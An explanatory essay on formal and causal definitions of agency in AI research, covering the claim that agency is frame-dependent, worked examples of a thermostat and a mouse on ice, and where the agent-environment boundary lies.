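# Frame-dependent and causal definitions of agency in formal AI research

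## What would a formal definition of agency have to settle?

Agency is, roughly, the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward a goal. Biologists, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers all use the word, and most would agree that a person has agency and a rock rolling down a hill does not. Cases in between are harder, such as a thermostat that switches a boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, or a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor gets dusty. Two engineers could agree on every fact about how these machines are wired and still disagree about whether either is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take up this puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ask which principles could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency.

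Recent papers on AI define agency in conflicting ways. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines it as persistent, goal-directed computation that works out its courses of action as it goes, with limited resources, in an environment that includes people and is not fully specified. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets five requirements: standing intent, perception of a situation, a judgement of what in it matters, a constrained choice, and feedback that leads to revision. Under this definition, a system that lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, the pursuit of goals through multi-step planning, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. A thermostat would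 not qualify because it does not plan. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree and describe systems by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. On their account, a robot vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva are agents with low profiles, a motion-sensitive light switch is barely an agent, and a grain of sand in a current is not one.

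All of these definitions rely on words such as goal, choice and perception, which are about as hard to apply to a thermostat as the word agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made the same criticism of earlier definitions in *Defining Agency* (2009). One of their examples, from a standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. That description fits nearly anything if interpreted generously. In the thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), Biehl tried to replace such words with mathematics, and defined entities, actions and perceptions inside simple simulated universes but left the pursuit of goals undefined.

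A formal definition of agency has to state conditions on a mathematical description of a system, precisely enough that two people who accept the description must also agree on whether the system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a definition would help with safety, because an AI system that competently pursues a goal can be dangerous in situations its designers did not foresee, and a safety analysis can go wrong if the analyst misidentifies the agent.

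### The intentional stance

Dennett's own answer, in *True Believers* (1981), starts from three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, one predicts from what the thing consists of and the laws of physics. With the design stance, one ignores the insides and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. In chess, for example, a player usually has a great many legal moves, but assuming that the player wants to win cuts the likely ones to perhaps half a dozen.

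An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett's example is a lectern in a lecture room. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because this story adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. The rock on the hill fails for the same reason.

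A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, since one can credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same mechanism, attached to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little ties those beliefs to heat. As the device gains a camera, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it suits fewer and fewer other roles. For Dennett, this closer fit between a device and its surroundings gives its internal states definite content.

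Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but Dennett holds that whether it then predicts well is an objective fact, so agency does not depend only on the observer. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless different finger movements and sounds all amount to ordering the same 500 shares. For formal purposes, the idea lacks a scale. Dennett asks that the stance predict a system "reliably and voluminously", but he does not specify how well it must predict, which rival prediction to compare it with, or which candidate goals to consider.

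### Four conditions

Abel and colleagues work from a checklist, which they adapt from Barandiaran and colleagues. A system has agency only if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings (individuality).
2. It is the source of its own actions.
3. It has a goal or norm that regulates its dealings with its environment (normativity).
4. It adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal (adaptivity).

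The original list had three entries because Barandiaran and colleagues treated the last two as one. Their test cases show why they thought all three were necessary.

| Interaction | Is the system an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does it follow a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
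| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether something is an agent depends on the interaction, so the same person can be an agent when reaching for a cup but not when trembling. In their final definition, Barandiaran and colleagues also make agency relative to a particular coupling between a system and its environment.

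They also read the conditions strictly, so the system itself has to draw its boundary and generate its norms. A bacterium does this by building and repairing its own membrane, and by depending on food to go on existing. A typical robot owes its unity to its mechanical structure and to performance criteria that a designer or observer finds useful, so it fails the first condition, as does a thermostat. They still leave room for agents that are not alive. They defend this strict reading with a regress argument. If a system were an individual only because an observer had marked it off, that observer would need a second observer to be an individual, and so on without end.

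Abel and colleagues keep the checklist of four conditions but drop the strict reading of it. They hold that the conditions yield an answer only after someone has made certain choices, which together they call a reference frame. The regress counts against the claim that observers bring agents into being, but it is a weaker objection to this position, because anyone who measures a system, even a bacterium, has to specify which system they are measuring. It remains open how free that choice is. Barandiaran and colleagues think that the bacterium's own organisation determines its boundary.

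### A mouse on ice

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, supplies much of the vocabulary for making such conditions exact. The agent is the system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and the environment is everything it interacts with. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps the agent's observations to its actions. Researchers usually model the interaction as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the new state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A utility function represents a goal by scoring outcomes, and in reinforcement learning the score is usually the total reward.

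Kenton and colleagues use a small example in which a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

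As a Markov decision process this has one starting state, two actions and a single step. Each choice can succeed in two ways, either because the mouse goes where it meant to and the cheese is there, or because it slips and the cheese happens to be on the other side:

- Expected utility of choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Expected utility of choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

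A mouse that chooses right with probability π can therefore expect 0.3 + 0.4π. That gives 0.50 for a mouse that tosses a coin, and the best policy is to choose right every time.

Always turning right does not make something an agent, though, because a clockwork toy that can only turn right also scores 0.70. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but nobody supposes the rock is trying to stop the water.

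To tell the mouse from the toy, one has to ask what each would do if the world worked differently. Researchers frame such questions using a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow means direct causal influence. The mouse's graph has variables for its choice (D), its position (X) and its utility (U). One arrow runs from D to X and another from X to U. No arrow runs directly from D to U, because the choice affects utility only through the mouse's position. The cheese has no variable of its own, but its location is reflected in the probability of 0.9 that governs how utility depends on position. A modeller could just as well have given the cheese a variable with an arrow to U.

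An intervention sets a variable from outside the model, or changes how the variable depends on its causes. Setting a variable is different from observing it. Someone who sees the coin-tossing mouse on the right-hand square should put the probability that it chose right at 0.75, but someone who lifts the mouse onto that square learns nothing about its choice, so the probability stays at 0.5. Grit that stopped the slipping altogether would change how the mouse's position depends on its choice, making choosing right worth 0.9 and choosing left 0.1. If someone instead moved the cheese so that it was on the right with probability 0.1, the toy would still turn right and its expected value would be only 0.30, while a mouse that knew about the move would do better to choose left.

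The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that, in the account of causation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an intervention is any suitable causal process that comes from outside, with no essential connection to human action. A causal definition of agency would be circular if it relied on agents to do the intervening, so it needs a concept of intervention that does not require them.

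The example also relies on labels that a definition should justify. Whoever drew the graph already knew that D was a decision and that U was what the mouse wanted. Kenton and colleagues aimed to derive those labels from experiments.

### A property or a relation?

Theorists disagree about what kind of thing agency is, and this dispute underlies the technical work. One side holds that agency is a property a system has or lacks, perhaps in degrees, and that a good enough test could measure it. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) take this side in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that if agency depends on an observer's frame, as Abel and colleagues claim, it is no longer an objective feature of the system. Relational theorists hold instead that agency arises among people, things and practices and that no single entity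 has it. Abel and colleagues fit neither side neatly, since they deny that agency has a value apart from a frame but still ask about the agency of single systems.

Kagan and colleagues offer a test that sorts systems by how they process an input. A Class I system keeps no memory and passes the input on, perhaps scaled and with some noise. A Class II system has internal states and transforms the input so that nobody could recover it from the output, but it always follows the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes with the system's own activity. They consider Class III processing necessary but not sufficient for agency.

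Kagan and colleagues think a thermostat should fail this test, and it does, but its exact class is less clear. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is itself an on/off device. The difference is presumably whether one's model of the thermostat includes a memory of whether the boiler is already running. If so, the measurement still depends on how one chooses to describe the system, though here the thermostat fails either way. Kagan and colleagues also concede that the boundary between a system and its environment is fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

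A theorem would support the property side if it showed that every reasonable choice of boundary and variables leads to the same verdict, or that the system's own organisation singles out one choice as correct. Neither result would prove that the four conditions are the right ones, because that depends on judgements about cases like the tremor and the kitten. The relational side would gain support from a system with two equally good descriptions, one on which it is an agent and one on which it is not. Such a system would rule out a frame-independent verdict but leave open whether agency exists only in relations. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the carriage and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both figures. If agency is like speed in this respect, researchers can measure it once they fix a frame, and relational theorists need a separate argument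 that no single entity has it.

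## Why would agency depend on a frame of reference?

For Abel and colleagues, sixteen researchers who nearly all work at Google DeepMind, a reference frame consists of four choices, one for each condition on the checklist:

1. a boundary between what is inside the agent and what is outside it
2. a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
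3. a principle for deciding whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal
4. a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that nobody can judge whether a system meets a condition for agency without making the choice that condition depends on, and concludes that any measurement of agency has to be relative to a frame.

### The four claims

For the boundary, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick held by a person can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. One could object that drawing a boundary only means choosing which system to talk about. They accept that this choice may differ in kind from the other three, but say their argument does not rest on it alone.

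The second claim concerns the source of action. A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own fall, because the energy comes from the ball and its operator. Drawing this distinction in a causal model requires a list of variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about agency depend on that list.

The third claim is that almost any behaviour fits some goal. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a general version of this claim in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They treat a system as a rule that turns past inputs into outputs, and they interpret it by attributing to it a belief about its surroundings and an event that it tries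 to make as likely as possible. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, a system without randomness can be interpreted as believing that if it ever departs from what it in fact does, it will permanently lose all chance of success, which makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever help to explain a real system, but their framework has no way to rank one interpretation above another, so excluding the rock requires a test from outside the framework.

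The claim about adaptation has the longest history. Abel and colleagues cite the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article from the 1960s, treats adaptation as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and the purpose a designer or observer assigns to it.

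The mathematical support offered for frame dependence comes from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from a set of policies, called a basis, and a learning rule that picks one policy from the basis after each new experience. Theorem 3.1 states that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases leave out the agent's own policy but still allow some learning rule to reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly. One can therefore describe any agent as if it were searching through other policies.

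A thermostat can be a "continual learning agent" relative to one basis but not another. Suppose it switches a boiler on when the room falls below 19°C, switches it off when the room rises above 21°C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the basis contains only the policies "always heat" and "never heat", neither matches the thermostat's policy, but a learning rule can reproduce it by picking "always heat" whenever the room drops below 19°C and "never heat" whenever it passes 21°C. In a room that keeps warming and cooling, the rule never stops switching between the two, so the thermostat is a continual learning agent relative to this basis. If someone adds the thermostat's own policy to the basis, the rule can pick that policy from the start and never switch, so the thermostat is no longer a continual learner. *Adaptive Control Theory* makes the same point about a simple servo, a device that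 corrects its own errors by feedback, which becomes adaptive if one takes the available policies to be those with a fixed output voltage.

### One thermostat, two verdicts

Abel and colleagues sketch two frames for a thermostat but do not judge the thermostat against each condition. The table below does this for the 19-to-21-degree thermostat under one lenient and one strict frame.

| Condition | Lenient frame | Met? | Strict frame | Met? |
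|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The boundary is the casing, including the dial | Yes | The boundary is the casing without the dial, since the householder turns it | Yes |
| Source of action | The variables are the current temperature, the switch and the boiler | Yes | The variables are all past temperatures, the dial setting and the boiler | No |
| Goal | A goal counts if it predicts the device better than guessing does | Yes | A goal counts only if it predicts the device better than its wiring diagram does | No |
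| Adaptation | Any change in output that follows a change in input counts | Yes | Only a change in the rule that links inputs to outputs counts | No |
| Agent? | | Yes | | No |

In the second row, the boiler may be on or off at 20°C, and the current temperature does not determine which. That depends on the position of the switch, so in the lenient frame something inside the device contributes to the action. In the strict frame, the whole temperature record and the dial setting both lie outside the device, and they are enough to work out the position of the switch once the room has crossed either threshold.

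In the third row, someone who attributes to the thermostat the goal of keeping the room near 20°C can predict that opening a window in winter will start the boiler. Attributing this goal gives better predictions than guessing, but no better than the rule "on below 19, off above 21", which predicts everything the device does.

Changing only one choice is enough to reverse the conclusion. Someone who keeps the lenient frame but adopts the strict standard of adaptation will also conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

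### Does the conclusion follow?

A critic could object that the last two conditions in the table give the words "goal" and "adaptation" two different meanings, rather than describing the thermostat from two frames of reference. A person who is 175 centimetres tall counts as tall by one standard and not by another, but that does not make height in centimetres relative. By contrast, choosing a boundary or variables is closer to choosing whether to measure a train passenger's speed against the carriage or the track.

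Abel and colleagues expect agency to remain frame-dependent however people refine its definition. They may be right, but a sharper definition would leave fewer choices in the frame. Once researchers agreed on what counts as a goal and as adaptation, they would only have to choose the boundary and the variables. Whether those choices still affected if a system counts as an agent would be a mathematical question about each system.

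The four claims are also weaker than the conclusion, which covers any measurement of any system. The first is that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, the second is that two sets of variables disagree in some cases, the third is that the verdict on goals depends on an outside reference point for nearly all systems, and the fourth is that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. Combining the conditions does not justify the broader conclusion, because a system that fails one condition in every frame fails overall in every frame, even if its other results vary.

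The claim that agency depends on a frame of reference is easier to defend as a rule about reporting. Under this rule, a verdict on whether a system is an agent is incomplete unless it states the boundary, variables and tests used. The rule can apply to every system, including those that get the same verdict in every frame.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but disagreement between frames does not establish this, since one of the frames could be wrong. They were more guarded in 2023, when they conjectured that any definition of continual learning must rest on some arbitrary reference object but also wrote that in practice "the choice of basis is not arbitrary", because memory, computing power and the problem at hand limit which policies a designer can use. Their 2025 paper leaves open how to choose a frame, but mentions Dennett's intentional stance as a possible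 guide, which would mean choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If that criterion picked out one best frame for each system, judgments about agency would still be relative to a frame, but there would be little left to disagree about.

### Attempts at a formal version

Abel and colleagues describe their case as "purely philosophical". They do not define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, and name both as next steps. Both are difficult partly because the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan pointed out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

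Several later papers formalise pieces of the idea. In May 2025 the same sixteen authors published *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, which defines two quantities for any system that exchanges signals with an environment. Plasticity is how much the system's observations influence its actions, and empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. Both are measured in bits of information. The authors speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero.

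For example, suppose a simplified thermostat has a sensor that reads only "cold" or "warm", and the thermostat heats exactly when the last reading was cold. The next reading is cold with probability 0.2 after heating and 0.8 after not heating.

- **Plasticity.** Someone who knows only the thermostat's past actions faces a 0.2-to-0.8 uncertainty about its next one, which amounts to about 0.72 bits. The readings remove all of that uncertainty, so plasticity is 0.72 bits per step.
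- **Empowerment of the policy it actually runs.** This is zero. Anyone who knows the past readings already knows what the thermostat did, so its actions carry no further information about the next reading.
- **Empowerment over all the policies it could run.** This is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits per step, which a policy that heats at random would achieve.

Under the speculative definition, then, the thermostat is an agent only if one counts the policies it might have run, not just its own. The environment also matters, because in a fully deterministic one every system has zero plasticity, since its observations could not have been different. Abel and colleagues note that measuring the influence on a system's memory or beliefs, instead of on its actions, could avoid this result. The choice of what to measure would then also be part of the frame.

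Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the goal explicit. An observer first picks a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. In a steady cold winter, with the room always between 19°C and 21°C, the thermostat from the table passes this test, but it would fail if the observer had picked 22°C to 25°C. Virgo and colleagues say that the good set belongs to the observer and is not a physical property of the system. They add that the choice of interpretation is still "not arbitrary", because the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system's behaviour.

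*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, usually that the agent responds in the best available way. The paper uses mechanism variables, which represent how other variables depend on their causes. Examples include a decision rule and the chance of slipping on ice. A decision rule belongs to an agent if it is a rational response to the utility function whatever values the other mechanism variables take. Any decision rule meets this condition if the utility function scores all outcomes equally, so the paper also requires a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A thermostat whose thresholds nobody ever adjusts is at most a trivial agent, because its rule stays the same even if heating starts to cool the room.

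The definition of agency in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) covers most of a frame. Its user has to specify what counts as outside the system, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead to look, how the system maintains itself and which states count as safe. The system is an agent if it can stay within the safe states, holds together as an object and can affect what lies outside it. The paper compares systems only when all of these choices match. The definition does not separately require the system to adapt to its inputs.

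*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026), a later paper by three of the original sixteen authors, moves further from the usual picture. It proposes a "subjective and relational" model in which an agent and its environment jointly create the state that the agent acts on. It sketches a mathematics for this model using complex numbers and leaves the full development to later work. None of these papers proves the general claim that every measurement of agency depends on a frame.

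### Systems that fail in every frame

Some of the same research, however, supports verdicts about agency that do not depend on the choice of environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a system has zero plasticity relative to every set of environments if it always acts in the same way, or if its actions depend only on the time or on its own past actions. A thermostat jammed in the off position is such a system. If agency requires any plasticity, the jammed thermostat is not an agent relative to any set of environments. Moving the boundary to include a householder who notices the cold and lights a fire would give a verdict about a different system.

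The theorem about bases allows a basis relative to which the jammed thermostat is searching forever. Suppose one policy heats only on odd-numbered minutes and another only on even-numbered ones. Switching every minute to whichever policy is not heating reproduces a device that never heats. This construction is valid, but it is hard to think of a reason for using it. If frames like this count, frame-dependence is nearly guaranteed and we learn little about the thermostat from it. The interesting claim is about plausible frames, and Abel and colleagues do not say what makes a frame plausible.

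Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, combining several variables into one in a coarser model of a system does not make the group a non-trivial agent in that model. First, no mechanism in the group responds to any other mechanism. Second, the coarser model preserves every distinction among the direct causes of the grouped variable. Third, every possible change to a mechanism in the coarser model corresponds to a change in the detailed one. In other words, a set of parts with fixed rules does not become an agent just by being described as one thing. The result covers only changes of scale, but theorems of this kind would limit how much agency can depend on the frame of reference.

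Guaranteeing that a system passes in every frame is harder, because all four conditions would have to hold even in the strictest one. A person would do much better than a thermostat in the strict frame above, because people revise their rules, and knowing what someone wants usually predicts their behavior better than any description of their wiring we could write today. But a frame whose variables are particle positions, like the one Dennett's Martians use, contains nothing that corresponds to an action or a goal. To claim that people are agents in every plausible frame, one has to exclude this frame with an argument about what agency is for.

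### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependent definitions, arguing that they make agency a matter of perspective. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a similar concern that judgments based on an outside observer's interpretation may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

As stated, the objection confuses being relative with being subjective. *Adaptive Control Theory* had already separated the two, holding that "adaptive" depends on a point of view, but that once people agree on one, well-defined procedures determine how adaptive a controller is. The article describes one such test, which reverses the sign of the input during a tracking task. A simple servo then amplifies its own errors and oscillates, whereas a human operator reverses their response in less than half a second.

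The comparison with speed makes the frame-dependent view look stronger than it is. Anyone who knows a passenger's speed relative to the carriage and the carriage's speed relative to the track can calculate the passenger's speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting a judgment about agency in one frame into a judgment in another. Until someone finds one, judgments from different frames are separate facts, and it is unclear whether they describe the same property.

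Kagan and colleagues instead propose three classes, each with an equation in which I is the input, R is the output and ε is random noise.

- **Class I:** R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t), where the factor α does not depend on the input.
- **Class II:** R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t), where the transformation T is fixed.
- **Class III:** R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + ε(t), where the next transformation, T(t+1), depends on the current transformation and the current output.

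They simulated one device of each class: a thermostat switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received) and a memristor with extra feedback that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. They drove each device with a sine wave and plotted its output against its input. The thermostat's points fell on two straight lines, which indicates no memory. The plain memristor kept tracing the same loop, which indicates memory without adaptation. The third device's loop drifted over time, and they take this drift as the sign of adaptation. Only the third device meets their necessary condition for agency.

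In this simulation, an external clock flips the thermostat's switch at regular intervals, regardless of the input. A real on/off thermostat instead applies a threshold to the temperature, so one cannot tell from its being on whether the room is at 12°C or 18°C. Kagan and colleagues require that the input to a Class I system be recoverable, and they list thresholding among the things a Class II transformation can do. By their own criteria, the ordinary on/off thermostats they put in Class I belong in Class II with the bang-bang thermostats.

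One can also describe a thermostat so that it reaches Class III. The 19-to-21-degree thermostat has a fixed rule and a one-bit memory of whether the boiler is running, which suggests Class II. But one can equally say that it has two rules, "heat if the room is below 21°C" while the boiler is running and "heat if the room is below 19°C" while it is off. Each output then selects the rule for the next step, as the Class III equation requires. The plain memristor can be redescribed in the same way, since its output current changes its internal state, which sets the resistance that transforms the next input. Kagan and colleagues anticipate this and reply that the memristor's underlying law stays fixed, but the laws that govern the third device's slow adjustments are fixed too. A device's class therefore depends on which changing quantities one counts as part of the rule and which as memory, and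 this decision is very close to the choice of a basis.

Kagan and colleagues' measurements support their view better than their equations do. A thermostat driven by a steady sine wave would retrace the same path however one described its rule, so it would show no drift and no adaptation. But that result depends on the input signal and on how long the experimenter watches, because a device that adapts over weeks would show no visible drift in the 50 seconds of output that they plotted. They obtain an objective answer by fixing in advance a standard of adaptation, which is the fourth part of a reference frame.

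## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

Reinforcement learning starts from a boundary between the agent and its environment. An action is whatever crosses from the agent to the environment, and an observation is whatever crosses the other way. Moving the boundary therefore changes what counts as an action, an observation and a policy. The boundary can look obvious in a computer game, because programmers write separate code for the game and the player, but it is less obvious when the agent has a body or uses tools.

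In Bohr's example, a person feels their way through a dark room with a stick. If they grip it firmly, they feel the floor at its tip, as if the stick were part of the arm, but if they hold it loosely, they feel the stick itself as an object in the hand. Anna Harutyunyan's essay *What Is an Agent?* (2020), which Abel and colleagues cite alongside Bohr, notes that the boundary around the person could plausibly include or exclude the stick. For the same movements, the observation is a bump at the tip if the stick is inside the boundary, or pressure on the palm if it is outside. Gupta's *The Agent-Environment Boundary* suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment, which fits a person getting used to the stick.

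### What changes when the boundary moves

The same problem arises in software. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to play Atari video games. Programmers usually shrink each screen to a lower resolution before a neural network processes it. The shrinking can count as part of the environment, so that the agent sees small, coarse pictures, or as the agent's first step, so that it sees the full screen. Abel and colleagues add that the agent could include the random number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. In Jiang's most extreme case, the environment's state is the entire memory of the computer that runs the game, including the generator behind the game's chance events, so under this description nothing in the game is random after it starts.

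Many learning algorithms behave identically under all these descriptions, but the theory about them does not. Much of that theory rests on value functions, which give the total reward an agent can expect from each state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary:

- the value functions, both for a given policy and for the best one
- the best policy itself and the return it can expect
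- the Bellman error, which measures how far an estimate of a state's value disagrees with the next reward plus the estimate for the next state

The expected return of a fixed policy from the start of the game does not depend on the boundary between agent and environment. Anyone can estimate it by running the program many times and averaging the scores, without deciding where that boundary lies.

For example, suppose situations A and B are equally likely and the agent has only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent earns 0.5 on average whether or not its input reveals which situation it is in. Its only candidate value function assigns 0.5 to everything. If the input reveals the situation, the true values are 1 and 0, and the candidate has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the input hides it, A and B count as one situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the candidate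 is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees a return of at least 0.5 when the situation is hidden but only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 when it is revealed, which is useless because rewards are never negative.

Moving the boundary can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose an episode ends in one of two hidden states, each of which rewards a different button, and the agent's earlier actions affect which state is likelier. An agent that cannot see the state should make one state as likely as possible and press the matching button. An agent that can see the state will always press the right button, so it has no reason to influence which state occurs. Jiang uses a case like this to show that demonstrations by an agent that sees the state can be useless to one that doesn't.

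Data alone may not show which description is correct. A learner that meets every situation only once cannot tell whether the situation or a coin toss determines its rewards. An experimenter who can rerun the program from an earlier state could tell the difference, but would have to decide what to restore, which amounts to choosing a boundary between agent and environment. Restoring the whole memory replays the same random numbers, while repeating only the earlier screens and actions allows new ones.

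### The mouse's feet

Kenton and colleagues' example of a mouse on ice shows how where we draw the boundary between an agent and its environment affects our judgements about the agent. The mouse always chooses to go right, and it moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

If the boundary puts the mouse's feet outside the agent, the mouse's output is its choice, and slipping is part of the environment. Choosing right is still worth 0.70, and no policy does better.

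Now suppose the boundary includes the feet, so that the output is the square where the mouse ends up. The best rule is to end up on the right every time, which is worth 0.90. The actual mouse ends up there only three times in four, so it still earns 0.70 and falls 0.20 short, even though the same behaviour is optimal when the feet are outside the boundary.

A computer simulation allows a third description, in which the program draws the random numbers for the slip and the cheese in advance and the agent's input includes them. An agent that used this information would always reach the cheese.

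| Boundary | Best possible value | Value of always choosing right | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet outside | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Feet inside | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Feet outside, random numbers visible | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The third column stays the same because the expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary. The best available behaviour does depend on it, so any measure that uses this as a standard of comparison, including some scores for goal-directedness, can change when the boundary moves.

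Whether 0.90 is a fair standard depends on which of the mouse's bodily limits the modeller accepts as given. No mouse can walk on ice without slipping, so limiting the comparison to what the mouse's body can do would bring the best value back to 0.70. But a mouse with poor eyesight or a bad memory also does the best it can within its limits. Physical facts don't place the slipping in the agent or the environment alone, because friction depends on both the foot and the ice, and either grit on the ice or rubber boots on the mouse would prevent it.

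### Boundaries that a system draws for itself

Barandiaran and colleagues agree that observers can draw boundaries almost anywhere, but they take this as a reason to look for boundaries that do not depend on observers. In their example, a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone uses them as one. A clock's parts are physically joined, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact's identity is granted by people, while a living thing owns its identity.

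A simple cell's reactions produce its membrane, which keeps them concentrated enough to continue. The cell also controls what crosses the membrane by pumping ions through it. The cell's organisation determines which outside chemicals can affect it or keep it going, and in this way the cell defines its environment. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells of this kind up to human autonomy.

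Requiring an agent to make its own boundary settles some cases. Bohr's stick is outside the person however firmly they hold it, because the body neither makes nor repairs it, and the mouse's feet are inside the mouse. The requirement does not settle the calculation about the ice, because we can know that the feet are inside and the ice is outside without knowing which of them to attribute the slip to.

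Self-maintenance does not always pick out a single system, since an animal maintains itself and so do its cells. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) embrace this kind of plurality in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings in preparation for further interaction, and they hold that whether something is an agent depends on perspective. Ants can be agents, and so can the anthill. An atom can qualify if regarded as a combination of particles, but not if regarded as a single individual. Those who think an agent draws its own boundary could accept the ant example, since an observer who switches from ants to anthill is considering a different system. The atom is harder for them to accept, because the same object gains or loses agency depending on how it is described.

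A self-drawn boundary has proved difficult to define mathematically. Biehl discusses an attempt by Randall Beer using the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, keep re-forming as they move across the grid. Beer derived a glider's boundary from the closed loop of processes that regenerates it. He noted that further decisions are needed when the loop briefly breaks or turns into a different loop, and he gave no general definition.

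Biehl proposes a measure called complete local integration, which treats a pattern spread over space and time as an entity if every part of the pattern makes the rest more probable. For each way of dividing the pattern into parts, one divides the probability of the whole by the product of the parts' probabilities and takes the logarithm. The measure is the lowest of these results, and the pattern is an entity if it is positive. For example, suppose that each of two cells is on with probability 0.5 and that both are on together with probability 0.4. If the cells were independent, both would be on with probability 0.25, so the measure for the pattern "both on" is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. No observer has to choose the pattern's boundary, but someone still has to specify the cells and their probabilities. Biehl notes that soap bubbles would also count as entities, so the measure identifies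 individuals rather than agents, and that computing it exactly is not feasible for large systems.

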